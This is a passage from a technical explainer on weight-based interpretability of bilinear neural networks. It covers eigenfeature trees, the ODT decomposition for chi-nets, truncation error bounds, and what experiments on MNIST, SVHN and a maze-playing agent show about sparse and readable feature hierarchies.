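In one layer, removing eigenfeatures can change the output by at most the largest removed eigenvalue (in absolute size) times the squared length of the input. A second-layer eigenvalue gives no such assurance in terms of the image. It measures how much weight the second layer gives to a direction in h, but not how large h usually is in that direction. Suppose the second layer computes

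y = h₁² + ½h₂²

Ranking branches by eigenvalue depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Here the eigenvalues are 1 and ½, so someone who kept only one branch would keep h₁. If we halve the first layer's weights for h₂ and adjust the second layer to compensate, the network computes the same function, but the second layer's formula becomes h₁² + 2h₂², and they would keep h₂ instead.

A branch with a small eigenvalue at one layer can still have a large effect on the output. In a two-layer tree, the fourth power of a first-layer feature has the coefficient λμ², where λ is the second-layer eigenvalue and μ the first-layer one. A branch with λ = 0.2 and μ = 5 therefore has a coefficient of 5, five times that of a branch where both eigenvalues are 1. In a three-layer tree, the coefficient of the eighth power is λμ²ν⁴, where ν is the eigenvalue closest to the input, so the eigenvalues at that layer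 have the strongest influence. Yet the procedure starts at the output, and to keep the tree small it has to discard branches before decomposing the layers beneath them.

A partial remedy is to multiply each second-layer eigenvalue by the squared size of the first-layer interaction matrix for its branch. We can compute that size from the weights without decomposing the matrix, and in the example above the ranking would no longer depend on the scale of h₂. Another partial remedy is to run the network on real images and rank features by their average contribution. For the single-layer model, Pearce and colleagues found that the feature with the highest average contribution often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue. But this ranking depends on the choice of images, so it gives up one of the method's main advantages.

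Pruning within a branch is also difficult because the layer above squares the branch's total, so the error from removing a feature depends on which other features are active in the image. For example, removing a feature that adds 1 to the total changes the square by 1 if the other features sum to 0, but by 21 if they sum to 10.

Large contributions can also cancel. In the single-layer model for digit 1, the three images that most strongly activate the top positive eigenfeature are all fours. The top negative eigenfeature responds to horizontal lines across the middle of the image, so Pearce and colleagues expect it to cancel the positive feature's response to fours. Keeping the positive feature without the negative one would make fours look like ones. A cutoff by absolute size keeps both if both are large, but it can also keep one feature and drop another that offsets it. Pruning by size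 would also keep two large branches that cancel on almost every real image, and might remove a small branch that determines the answer.

Some cancellation happens between digits rather than within one tree. The classifier picks the highest score, so a branch that raises all ten scores equally has no effect on its answer, however large its eigenvalue. Starting the tree from the difference between two digits' unembedding vectors removes whatever the digits have in common. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) note in *Bilinear Decomposition* that subtracting the interaction matrices of two outputs gives the matrix for their difference. A tree for 6 minus 5 would explain why the network prefers one digit to the other, but covering every pair of the ten digits would take 45 trees.

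The researchers who proposed the tree did not expect it to scale. They thought it might help explain how features are built in toy models and might reveal submodules in networks made only of bilinear layers. They considered it unlikely to be useful by itself for very large models, or for realistic ones with attention (the operation that moves information between words in a transformer). Pearce and colleagues likewise called the approach feasible only for shallow models and said they were looking for ways to reduce the number of eigenvectors. In their October 2024 follow-up paper, they instead used sparse autoencoders on deeper models to supply the output directions for a single layer.

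Dooms and colleagues later compared two ways of ranking directions in a three-layer classifier of house numbers. Importance was spread over many directions when they decomposed each layer separately, but a few directions accounted for most of it when they ranked them by their weight in the whole network.

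## How can each layer be given one shared, ranked set of features?

ODT (Orthogonalisation, Diagonalisation and Truncation) is an algorithm that gives each layer of a deep bilinear network a single set of features, ranked by their weight in the whole network. Dooms and colleagues introduced it together with the χ-net, the type of network it works on.

### The χ-net as a tree of copies

The letter χ (chi) stands for "Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable". A χ-net appends a constant 1 to its input, then applies an embedding matrix E, L bilinear layers, and an unembedding matrix D that produces the outputs. The layers have no output matrix P because the next layer's matrices can absorb it. On photographs of house numbers, χ-nets with one to four layers scored between 83.8% and 86.5%, 1.5 to 2.2 points below ReLU networks of the same depth. A linear model scored 23%.

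Dooms and colleagues split each bilinear layer into two operations. The layer copies its input h, then combines the two copies using its bilinear tensor. Copying is the only nonlinear part. Doubling h doubles both copies, which quadruples every product hₚh_q. If the two copies were separate inputs, the layer would be linear in each of them, and linear algebra would apply.

The same method works for the whole network. The third layer of a three-layer χ-net takes two copies of the second layer's output, each computed by its own copy of the second layer. Each of those copies takes two copies of the first layer's output in the same way. The network therefore unfolds into a tree with one copy of D and of the third layer at the top, two copies of the second layer, four of the first, and eight of E, each with its own copy of the image. The branches of this tree are copies of the same weights, unlike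 those of an eigenfeature tree, which are different features.

The unfolded tree is a single tensor T, with one index for the output and one for each copy of the input. Applying T to identical copies of the input gives the network's output. At width 256 with ten outputs, T has about 1.8 × 10²⁰ entries, even counting from the embedded image rather than the pixels. That is too many to write out, but we can compute T's norm and its most important directions from the separate layers.

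### Undoing a change of basis in the next layer

ODT relies on the gauge symmetry between layers. Let h be the output of one layer, B an interaction matrix of the next, and h = Rg for some invertible matrix R. Then

hᵀBh = (Rg)ᵀB(Rg) = gᵀ(RᵀBR)g

so the lower layer can output g = R⁻¹h if the upper layer uses RᵀBR in place of B. R appears twice because the upper layer takes two copies of h, and both need the correction. ODT uses this freedom once to make the features of a layer orthonormal, and again to rotate them into order of importance.

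### The upward pass

Orthogonalisation starts at the input. For each layer, ODT writes the interaction matrix of each output as a single row of h² numbers, where h now stands for the width of the network, and stacks these rows into a matrix F with h rows. An RQ decomposition then factors F:

F = RQ, with QQᵀ = I

The rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R is triangular. ODT keeps Q as the new layer and moves R into the next layer by the rule above, replacing each interaction matrix B there with RᵀBR. It treats E the same way before the first layer. At the top, D absorbs the last R, so all the scaling and overlap in the network ends up in D.

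Working upwards makes entire subtrees orthonormal, not just single layers. Suppose the columns of W describe how the inputs of a layer depend on the image, and WᵀW = I. The outputs of the layer depend on two copies of the image through (W ⊗ W)Qᵀ, where ⊗ combines every entry of one matrix with every entry of the other. The overlaps between these outputs are

Q(WᵀW ⊗ WᵀW)Qᵀ = QQᵀ = I

so the property passes from each layer to the next.

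### The downward pass

Diagonalisation starts at the output. Once everything below D is orthonormal, the weight of a direction v in the last layer's output is |Dv|² = vᵀGv, where G = DᵀD is the Gram matrix of that layer's outputs.

To get the Gram matrix for the layer's inputs, ODT passes G down through the layer. In terms of the entries of the interaction matrices Bₖ,

(G_in)ₚᵣ = Σₖ Σₗ Σ_q (G_out)ₖₗ (Bₖ)ₚ_q (Bₗ)ᵣ_q

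The indices p and r belong to the copy of the input under study, and the sum over q runs over the other copy. Everything beneath that other copy is orthonormal and cancels, so it needs no further calculation. Since the interaction matrices are symmetric, the formula shortens to

G_in = Σₖ Σₗ (G_out)ₖₗ BₖBₗ

Dooms and colleagues' pseudocode leaves the sum over q implicit. *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format* (Grasedyck and Löbbert, 2017) writes out the same sum for trees whose nodes may each have different weights.

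ODT then finds the eigenvectors V and eigenvalues of each Gram matrix. The eigenvectors are the layer's shared basis, and the eigenvalues rank them. Here is the whole procedure:

```
Orthogonalise, from the input up
    factor E = RQ and replace E with Q
    for each layer, first to last:
        replace every B[k] with Rᵀ B[k] R
        flatten the B[k] into the rows of F
        factor F = RQ and replace F with Q
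    replace D with D R

Diagonalise, from the output down
    G = Dᵀ D
    store the eigenvectors V and eigenvalues of G
    for each layer, last to first:
        G = sum over k and l of G[k,l] B[k] B[l]
        store the eigenvectors V and eigenvalues of G

Truncate, at every layer boundary
    keep the columns of V with the largest eigenvalues
    multiply the outputs of the layer below by Vᵀ
    replace every B[k] in the layer above with Vᵀ B[k] V
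    (at the top, replace D with D V)
```

If ODT keeps all the columns of V, the network still computes exactly the same function.

Each layer needs only one Gram matrix calculation, even though the tree contains many copies of the layer. All copies have the same weights, and because each interaction matrix is symmetric, swapping a layer's two inputs doesn't change its output. The copies therefore occupy equivalent positions in the tree and have the same Gram matrix. Without symmetry, the left and right inputs would generally have different Gram matrices, built from the products BₖBₗᵀ and BₖᵀBₗ, and the number of non-equivalent positions would grow with depth.

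### ODT by hand

Take a network with two inputs, an embedding that leaves them unchanged, and two bilinear layers:

h₁ = x₁² + x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁²

y = 3h₁² − 6h₁h₂ + 5h₂²

Flattened in the order x₁x₁, x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂x₂, the first layer is

F = [[1, ½, ½, 0], [1, 0, 0, 0]]

The two rows overlap because both outputs contain x₁². The RQ decomposition separates them:

R = [[1/√2, 1], [0, 1]] and Q = [[0, 1/√2, 1/√2, 0], [1, 0, 0, 0]]

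The new first-layer outputs are g₁ = √2x₁x₂ and g₂ = x₁². The second layer's interaction matrix absorbs R:

Rᵀ[[3, −3], [−3, 5]]R = [[1.5, 0], [0, 2]]

so y = 1.5g₁² + 2g₂². Flattened, this layer is the single row (1.5, 0, 0, 2), which has length 2.5. ODT divides the row by 2.5, leaving (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8), and moves the factor 2.5 into D.

Now work down. At the top, G = 2.5² = 6.25. For the first layer's outputs,

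G = 6.25 × [[0.6, 0], [0, 0.8]]² = [[2.25, 0], [0, 4]]

and for the inputs,

G = 2.25 × [[0, 1/√2], [1/√2, 0]]² + 4 × [[1, 0], [0, 0]]² = [[5.125, 0], [0, 1.125]]

The diagonal entries add up to 6.25 every time. This sum, the trace, is the squared length of T, so it must be the same wherever one cuts the network. The Gram matrices in this example are already diagonal, so ODT only has to sort the features.

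| Where | Feature | Eigenvalue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer's outputs | x₁² | 4 | 64% |
| First layer's outputs | √2x₁x₂ | 2.25 | 36% |
| Inputs | x₁ | 5.125 | 82% |
| Inputs | x₂ | 1.125 | 18% |

Keeping only the top first-layer output gives y = 2x₁⁴. The missing part of T has length 1.5, which is 60% of T's length.

An eigenfeature tree for the same network starts from the original second-layer matrix, whose eigenvalues are 7.16 and 0.84. Pruning by eigenvalue would keep the branch with 7.16 and lose 76% of the length of T. Keeping the other branch would lose only 64%, because the first layer's output is much larger in that direction. ODT avoids this mistake by moving all the scaling into D before ranking.

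Truncation can also spoil the orthonormality that the upward pass created. Dropping x₂ from the inputs reduces √2x₁x₂ to zero, so its row becomes all zeros and no longer has length 1. This example supports Grasedyck and Löbbert, who warn that truncation will probably destroy orthonormality, whereas Dooms and colleagues write that the truncated network keeps its orthonormal layers. The truncated network is still valid, but running the downward pass on it again requires repeating the upward pass first.

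### What it costs

For a network with L layers of width h, each pass takes time of order h⁴ per layer, or L·h⁴ in total. The RQ decomposition of an h × h² matrix and the sum for a Gram matrix both take time of order h⁴. Each bilinear tensor needs memory of order h³, which Dooms and colleagues identify as the main obstacle in wide networks. At width 256, one tensor has 16.8 million entries, which is easy to store. At width 4,096, it has 69 billion entries and takes 275 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

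Some of this memory may be avoidable. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, who adapted the recursion to compare two networks, compute the overlaps between a layer's outputs directly from its weight matrices, without building the bilinear tensor. For a layer with h inputs and h hidden units, their calculation takes time of order h³ and memory of order h². Their recursion runs from the input up, so it corresponds to the upward pass of ODT.

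Truncating a bilinear tensor to fewer features saves storage over the layer's original weights only if few enough features are kept. A layer of width 256 has 131,072 weights in its two matrices, while a tensor truncated to r features on every side has r³ entries, so the tensor is smaller only when r is 50 or less. Storing entries that are equal by symmetry only once raises the limit to 63.

### Hierarchical singular value decomposition

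ODT adapts a method from numerical mathematics. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms ranked by size, and keeping only the largest terms gives the best approximation possible with that many terms. *Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors* (Grasedyck, 2009) extends this to tensors with many indices by splitting the indices into two groups, splitting each group again, and continuing down a tree. This extension is the same as the ordinary SVD when there are two indices, and its approximations are almost the best possible when there are more.

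In a χ-net's unfolded tree, a wire is a connection that carries a copy of some layer's output upwards. For any one wire, T can be arranged as a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, whose rows correspond to the copies of the image below that wire and whose columns correspond to the output and all the other copies of the image. This matrix is far too large to decompose directly, but the part below the wire is orthonormal, so the small Gram matrix contains all the information needed, and its eigenvalues are σ₁², σ₂² and so on.

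Grasedyck and Löbbert describe the same procedure of orthogonalising upwards, computing Gram matrices downwards, and then truncating. In their trees, each node has its own weights, so the procedure takes on the order of d·h⁴ operations for d inputs and h features per node. A χ-net with L layers has 2^L copies of its input but needs only L calculations because the copies share weights. With ten layers, the tree contains 1,023 bilinear tensors, but only ten are distinct.

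### How large the error can be

Dropping directions on a single wire changes T by a known amount, because the squared length of the missing part is the sum of the discarded σ². To bound the error from truncating every wire, start at the output and go down. Let w be the tensor after truncating some of the wires, and let π be the projection that truncates the next one. Then

T − πw = (T − πT) + π(T − w)

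The two parts on the right are at right angles, since π turns the first into zero and leaves the second unchanged. By Pythagoras,

‖T − πw‖² = ‖T − πT‖² + ‖π(T − w)‖² ≤ ‖T − πT‖² + ‖T − w‖²

So each wire adds at most its own discarded σ² to the squared error. The tree has one wire at the top, then two, then four, up to 2^L wires above the copies of E. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 2^L = 2^(L+1) − 1 wires. For a relative error of at most ε, it is enough that on every wire

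Σ discarded σ² ≤ ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) × Σ all σ²

and then ‖T − T′‖ ≤ ε‖T‖, where T′ is the truncated tensor. Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil (2018), in *Learning with tree-based tensor formats*, give this condition for general trees.

To guarantee an error of 10% in a three-layer network, ODT may discard only 0.067% of the squared weight at each layer. Since errors near the input count once for every copy, it makes sense to discard more weight near the output. In the worked example, truncating the first layer's outputs affects two wires, so the bound on the squared error is 2 × 2.25 = 4.5, twice the actual value.

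Dooms and colleagues state the condition in terms of Frobenius norms of the Gram matrix G and its truncated version G′:

‖G‖² − ‖G′‖² ≤ ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) × ‖G‖²

The two forms do not agree. The squared Frobenius norm of a symmetric matrix is the sum of its squared eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of G are already σ², so this version adds up σ⁴. Fourth powers make small singular values look even smaller, and the condition can therefore allow too much truncation. Consider a single bilinear layer with 101 inputs:

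y = x₁² + 0.1(x₂² + … + x₁₀₁²)

One value of σ² is 1 and the other hundred are 0.01, so they total 2. Keeping only x₁ discards half of that total, which is an error of 71%. But the discarded σ⁴ sum to only 0.01 out of 1.01, so with three wires the Frobenius condition would imply an error of about 17%. When all the inputs are 1, the true output is 11 and the truncated network gives 1.

The mistake probably comes from treating the eigenvalues of G as singular values, which is how the paper describes them. Replacing the squared Frobenius norms with traces corrects it. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's truncation experiments, because they measured accuracy directly. In those experiments, about 70% of the house-number classifier's directions could be removed without reducing its accuracy.

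With the corrected condition, the argument of Grelier and colleagues also guarantees that ODT's truncation error is at most √(2^(L+1) − 1) times the smallest error of any tree with the same number of features on each wire, even one whose copies have different weights. For three layers, this factor is about 3.9. *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014) gives a similar factor, √(2d − 3), for Grasedyck's method on a balanced tree with d indices. *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), a list of open questions from a workshop, reports that no known polynomial-time algorithm improves on this kind of bound in general.

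None of these results bounds the number of wrong answers. With L layers, the output for an image x can change by up to ‖T − T′‖ · ‖x‖^(2^L), so with three layers the bound grows with the eighth power of the length of x. Dooms and colleagues left bounding the loss (the quantity that training minimises) to future work.

### Weight in the tensor and use on real data

An eigenvalue in ODT measures how much of the squared length of T passes through a feature on one wire. This squared length, ‖T‖², equals the average squared length of the output when each copy of the input receives a different random vector, with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. But in the real network all the copies receive the same image, and its pixels are neither independent nor centred on zero.

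When every copy of the input is the same, matrices with equal norms can give different average squared outputs. For one output xᵀQx with independent Gaussian inputs, a formula from Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues gives an average squared output of 2‖Q‖² + (tr Q)², where tr Q is the sum of the eigenvalues. A matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 1 has the same norm as one with eigenvalues 1 and −1, but the averages are 8 and 4. The norm of T can also differ between two networks that compute the same function, because ODT symmetrises each layer separately rather than T as a whole.

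Real data can reverse the ranking. In the worked example, x₁² ranks above √2x₁x₂, so ODT would discard √2x₁x₂. But if x₁ is usually about 0.1 and x₂ about 3, √2x₁x₂ produces nearly all of the output, because the term 3x₁²x₂² contributes 0.27 and the term 2x₁⁴ contributes 0.0002.

The ranking also depends on the units of the input. ODT removes any arbitrary scaling between layers, but it does not rescale the inputs themselves. If we measure x₂ in units twice as large, so that x₂ = 2z, the same function becomes 2x₁⁴ + 12x₁²z². The eigenvalue for the product feature rises from 2.25 to 36, while that for x₁² stays at 4. A researcher could rescale each input by its typical size in the data, but the ranking would then depend on a dataset. Dooms and colleagues mention including input statistics in the decomposition as ongoing work.

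This independence from data is also useful because a feature that matters only for rare inputs can have a large weight in T, even though it would hardly show up in an average over ordinary images.

### Why cross interactions remain

In *Introducing χ-nets*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues write that computing eigenvectors and folding them into the network "diagonalises the layer". This makes the Gram matrix diagonal, but the interaction matrices usually keep their off-diagonal entries because they rarely commute with one another.

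The last bilinear layer shows how the compromise works. Let Qₒ be its interaction matrix for output o, after the upward pass and including D. The Gram matrix for its inputs is

G = Σₒ Qₒ²

With a single output, G = Q², and the eigenvectors of Q are also eigenvectors of Q². ODT can then recover the eigenfeatures of Q and remove every cross interaction in that layer. With ten outputs, one per digit, the shared basis consists of the eigenvectors of a sum of ten squared matrices, and it generally diagonalises none of the ten. Squaring also removes the signs, so a direction that strongly favours a 6 gets the same rank as one that strongly counts against a 6.

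Cross interactions can remain in lower layers even when the network has only one output. In the worked example, the feature √2x₁x₂ is purely a cross interaction between the two input features.

Sometimes the Gram matrices give every direction the same weight. In the earlier example y = h₁h₂, with h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁² − x₂², the Gram matrices for the inputs and for the first layer's outputs are both ¼I, so ODT cannot select the readable description "multiply h₁ by h₂" over any rotated version of it.

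Truncation reduces the number of possible interactions but doesn't make them sparse. If ODT keeps 20 features at a layer's input, each output feature can still involve 190 cross interactions among them. A researcher could rotate the 20 features again to look for a sparser description. This wouldn't change the function the truncated network computes, but the features would no longer be ordered by weight.

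## Are the hierarchies found so far sparse and readable?

A hierarchy is sparse if each feature depends on only a few features from the layer below, and readable if a person can recognise the features and say what each combination does. A sparse hierarchy may still be unreadable. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish the length of a model's description from the difficulty of interpreting its parts, and argue that a simplification helps only if the reduction in length outweighs any added difficulty. Researchers often hope that short descriptions will also be easy to interpret, because networks and people may rely on the same regularities, but Gauderis and colleagues treat this as a conjecture.

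Most of the evidence comes from one three-layer χ-net, which Dooms and colleagues trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The network is sparse by several measures, but its first two layers mostly add features rather than multiply them, so it is a weaker example of a hierarchy of products than its depth suggests.

### The house-number classifier

Dooms and colleagues chose SVHN because it is harder than MNIST but doesn't require a huge model. They converted the photographs to greyscale, added random noise and trained for 20 epochs with strong weight decay. The embedding maps the pixels to 256 numbers, which pass through three bilinear layers with biases. During training, a normalisation step divided the activations by their average size. This average is fixed after training, so the researchers folded it into the neighbouring weights, which makes the network an exact polynomial.

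They also trained χ-nets and ReLU networks of other depths, with these test accuracies:

| Number of layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Two | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| Three | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| Four | 86.5% | 88.0% |

Since a linear model reached only 23%, a single bilinear layer accounts for most of the χ-net's performance. Going from one layer to three added 1.6 percentage points, the same gain as in the ReLU networks. Depth matters little for this task in either kind of network, so the task is a poor place to look for a deep hierarchy.

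### How much of the network can be removed

Using ODT, Dooms and colleagues removed about 70% of the directions without losing accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it only slightly. If the cuts fall evenly across the layers, about 77 of each layer's 256 directions remain after the smaller cut and about 26 after the larger one. Those 26 directions can still form 325 different pairs.

The loss dipped when about 90% of the directions were removed, then rose sharply with further cuts. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest that the network has a core that generalises well and a long tail of accidental correlations. Removing part of the tail might upset the balance within it, while removing all of it would help. Another possible explanation is that a truncated network produces smaller scores and so makes its mistakes less confidently, which would lower the loss because it penalises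 confident mistakes heavily. Comparing the sizes of the scores before and after truncation would help to distinguish these explanations.

Average accuracy can also hide the importance of small features in close decisions. Dooms and colleagues examined a 3 that looked like a 9. The strongest positive contribution came from a feature for 9, but many weaker negative features lowered the score for 9 enough that 3 scored slightly higher. Using only the top few features would have given the wrong digit.

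### More sums than products

The rows of the decomposed embedding can be displayed as images. Some look like edges in one part of the picture and others like rough digits. The interaction matrices of the first two bilinear layers are sparse, while those of the last layer are denser and combine many features.

The constant input explains much of this sparsity. Call the corner entry of an interaction matrix c, the rest of its first row b, and the block outside the first row and column M. The output is

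c + 2b·x + xᵀMx

Only M multiplies features together. In the first two layers, Dooms and colleagues found that interactions with the constant made up about 90% of the norm, so each output is mainly a weighted sum of a few earlier-layer features. With 77 features and a constant, such a matrix has 3,081 distinct entries, and only 78 of them involve the constant, so it is bound to look sparse.

Dooms and colleagues report effective dimensions of 2.1, 3.3 and 13.3 for the inputs to the three bilinear layers, and 5.7 for the output of the last. The constant distorts the count, so a value of 2.1 does not show that the first layer uses only two features. When a layer passes a feature on linearly, it multiplies the feature from one copy of its input by the constant from the other copy. After two layers do this, one of the four copies of the embedded image carries the feature and the other three carry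 the constant.

We can calculate how this would affect the effective dimension using a common formula, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which Pearce and colleagues use for eigenvalues. Suppose the last layer uses 14 equally important features and the first two layers are exactly linear. The constant then has half the weight at the second layer's input, with the 14 features sharing the rest, and three quarters of the weight at the first layer's input.

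| Input to | Measured | If the first two layers were linear |
|---|---|---|
| First bilinear layer | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Second bilinear layer | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Third bilinear layer | 13.3 | 14 (assumed) |

The match is close, assuming Dooms and colleagues used the same formula. When they left out the constant, they found an effective dimension of about 14 throughout, which they think reflects the complexity of the dataset. So the early layers pass about 14 features upwards rather than compressing the image into two or three, and most of the multiplying happens in the last layer.

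If M were zero throughout the first two layers, the three-layer network would reduce to a single bilinear layer, and its scores would be polynomials of degree two in the pixels instead of eight. The accuracy table is consistent with the network being close to this case, since a one-layer χ-net comes within 1.6 points.

The remaining products could still matter. If the constant accounts for 90% of the squared norm, M has about 32% of the norm, because the squared norms add. If the 90% refers to the norm itself, M has about 44%. The norm also ignores the sizes of the activations, so when two features are both large, their product can outweigh a sum that has larger weights. A direct test would set M to zero in both layers and measure the accuracy again, but Dooms and colleagues do not report one.

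The hierarchy found in the SVHN network is of a simpler kind, in which edges add up to larger shapes and the last layer multiplies the shapes. The two-layer MNIST classifier couldn't form one like this because, without biases, every output of its first layer had to be a combination of products of two inputs. Its tree of products was thus partly a consequence of the architecture. The SVHN network could also pass features on by addition, and it mostly did. But the datasets and training differed too, and the comparison runs on SVHN varied only the depth, so they can't show whether the task, the noise or the weight decay made the early layers nearly linear.

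### Where the digit pictures come from

The clearest pictures from the SVHN network depend on this near-linearity. For each digit, Dooms and colleagues took the interaction matrix of the last layer and found its top eigenvector. They then traced the eigenvector down to the pixels through the linear parts of the earlier layers. For a direction v in one layer's output, the linear part is

2Σₖ vₖbₖ

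where bₖ is the vector b for output k. Repeating this for the next layer down and then applying the embedding gives one weight per pixel. The results look like typical examples of the ten digits.

Other eigenvectors look like parts of digits. In the three digits that the paper shows in detail (2, 5 and 8), the first positive eigenvector often resembles the whole digit and the second its most prominent stroke. Many of the stroke detectors resemble Gabor filters, small patches of alternating light and dark stripes, and match a stroke in a range of positions. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret but tend to show a stroke that would turn the digit into another one, such as the stroke that closes the top of a 5 to make a 9.

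Unlike the images of first-layer eigenfeatures in a tree, these pictures are approximations, because the tracing leaves out every product in the first two layers. Dooms and colleagues do not report how well a picture predicts the real value of its eigenvector on test images. If the match is poor for some images, the picture could look exactly like a 5 even though the network also responds to something else.

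### Mixed meanings

A clean picture of an eigenfeature can still mislead about what the feature represents. When one eigenfeature covers two opposed patterns, such as the two slants of the digit 1, its value alone doesn't show which pattern was in the image.

Sometimes the network should learn both opposed patterns. Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer model to answer "true" when an image resembled either a particular 1 or its photographic negative. Almost all of the computation appeared in a single eigenfeature, whose positive part matched the 1 and whose negative part matched the inverted image. In a hierarchy, though, the ambiguity multiplies, because if two eigenfeatures each stand for two patterns, the product of their squares can be large for four combinations.

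Orthogonality causes a different problem. Suppose a layer responds equally to two overlapping strokes, a and b, each of length 1 and at an angle of 60 degrees. Its interaction matrix is

Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ

The eigenfeatures are (a + b)/√3, with eigenvalue 1.5, and a − b, with eigenvalue 0.5. Neither is one of the strokes. The first shows both strokes together and the second shows their difference, so a reader would have to interpret the two pictures jointly. If the strokes were at right angles, both eigenvalues would be 1 and any rotation of the pair would be an equally valid set of eigenfeatures, so the software might well return mixtures of the strokes.

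Pearce and colleagues expect the orthogonality of eigenfeatures to be a bigger problem when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest studying which eigenfeatures tend to be active together, or replacing eigenfeatures with learned sparse features that need not be orthogonal.

Mixing is also likely when patterns are rare and seldom appear together. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues imagine a version of MNIST in which each digit fills only one quarter of the image. They would expect a single eigenfeature to contain patterns for all four quarters. Let a, b, c and d be patterns of length 1 in the four quarters. On an image that contains only a, the single feature (a + b + c + d)/2 has a squared activation of ¼. Four separate features with eigenvalues of ¼ would give the same result. The results differ only when an image contains two of the patterns, in which case the mixed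 feature gives 1 and the separate ones give ½. The training data contain no such images, so training does not favour the separate features.

Many patterns in language rarely occur together, so the problem should be worse there. In a small language model, Pearce and colleagues found that the top positive eigenfeature for the word "swim" responded both to phrases such as "love to" and to mentions of putting on clothes, apparently because "swim" can start the word "swimsuit".

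### Noise and weight decay

Networks with nearly the same accuracy can have very different weights, some much easier to read than others. Without regularisation, the eigenfeatures of the 2024 MNIST models were speckled, with large values near the edges of the image, where pixels are rarely lit. Pearce and colleagues suspected that the models had overfitted to a few unusual digits. Adding noise to the input of every layer removed the large edge values and raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay smoothed out the speckle but lowered accuracy. With both noise and weight decay, the eigenfeatures were cleanest and accuracy was the same as with neither.

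Later in 2024, Pearce and colleagues tested the ingredients separately in one-layer models and reached somewhat different conclusions. Noise on the input pixels had the largest effect on the features, while noise on the activations had no measurable effect, though they note that their models may have been too shallow to show one. The earlier recipe had added noise in both places, so most of its effect may have come from the pixel noise. Weight decay hardly changed the top eigenvectors, but it shrank the long tail of small eigenvalues and so left fewer features to examine.

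Sparsity and readability therefore improved with different training choices. Weight decay made the list of eigenfeatures shorter, and input noise made the pictures cleaner. It is unclear whether noise also shortens the list, because Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that more noise leaves fewer important eigenvalues, but the measurements in their appendix show the opposite.

When the researchers shifted the training digits by up to seven pixels in each direction, the models learned the same pattern several times in different places, which made the list of features longer. MNIST digits are centred, so results on the standard dataset may understate how many features a network needs for more varied images.

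### Judging by eye

Pearce and colleagues call their assessment of the top eigenfeatures qualitative. They also found that the top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. This stability suggests that the patterns are not accidents of one run, but it can't show whether people interpret them correctly. In slides for a 2025 workshop, Dooms and colleagues state that the eigenvectors of deep χ-nets are interpretable because they correspond to typical digits, but the slides don't describe a study with readers.

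The same researchers criticise interpretability work that picks convenient examples. They partly avoid this problem themselves by ranking the features in each layer by importance and showing the top six. A stronger test would be to show people the pictures without labels and ask them to predict which new images activate each feature. People might do well on whole digits and badly on the negative eigenvectors, which both groups of researchers found less intuitive.

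### Other multilayer networks

Shortly before the SVHN paper, *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) studied a deeper bilinear network that learned to play simple video games, including one in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Keeping only two eigenfeatures per output channel in every convolutional layer restored the network's full performance.

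The algebra guarantees this apparent sparsity. Each channel multiplies the outputs of two filters, so its interaction matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues without the researchers removing any. They acknowledge that the result reveals nothing more detailed. Their last fully connected layer gives better evidence. It had many sizeable eigenvalues for each action, yet keeping only one eigenvector per action preserved a success rate of nearly 100%. But success rate is not a sensitive measure, since the agent could still solve mazes, though more slowly, after they removed the entire last convolutional layer.

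Oozeer and colleagues also found two eigenfeatures that together detect the cheese. The positive one responds most strongly at the cheese but also responds to other patterns, and the negative one cancels much of the response to those patterns. The researchers analysed each layer separately, so they did not show how such a detector is built from products of features in the layer below.

In 2026, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used SVHN again, but with one-layer models. They also compared stages in the training of a two-layer attention model, but did not break it down into a hierarchy of features. The three-layer SVHN network still appears to be the deepest bilinear network with a published layer-by-layer reading.

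The χ-net researchers say they want to extend their methods to convolutional networks and transformers. On their project site, CompInterp (2025), which includes an unfinished tutorial, they recommend combining ranked decompositions with methods that look for sparsity directly. The tutorial's chapter on experiments has a heading for chess but no results yet. Dooms and colleagues warn that deeper models may contain complicated interactions across several layers, which would be harder to interpret than the shallow structure they found in SVHN.

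## What does a hierarchy add to analysing one layer at a time?

The three-layer SVHN network was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than a one-layer network, and on MNIST a single bilinear layer classifies about 98% of digits correctly. Building a hierarchy takes much more work than one eigendecomposition, so it is worth building only if it lets us answer questions that we can't answer by analysing each layer separately.

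### What one layer's eigenfeatures explain

The single-layer classifiers of Pearce and colleagues consist of an embedding, one bilinear layer and an unembedding. The eigendecomposition gives an exact, ordered list of features for a class when that class's unembedding vector is used as the output direction.

For MNIST, the top positive eigenfeature of each digit shows either a typical example of the digit or a curve specific to it. In one of the models, the digit 5 has 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction stand out from zero. In the published version of the paper by Pearce and colleagues, the largest positive eigenvalue is 0.14 and the largest negative one is −0.18. The first two positive eigenfeatures detect the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5, each in a slightly different position, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. One of the negative eigenfeatures responds to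 an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have its horizontal stroke. For the digit 4, the top negative eigenfeature shows a pattern that would turn the 4 into a 9.

For Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, most features instead detect edges in one part of the picture, such as the gap between trouser legs, or the neck and sleeves of shirts, pullovers and coats. Squaring helps because an eigenfeature with positive weights on one side of an edge and negative weights on the other responds strongly only when the two sides differ in brightness.

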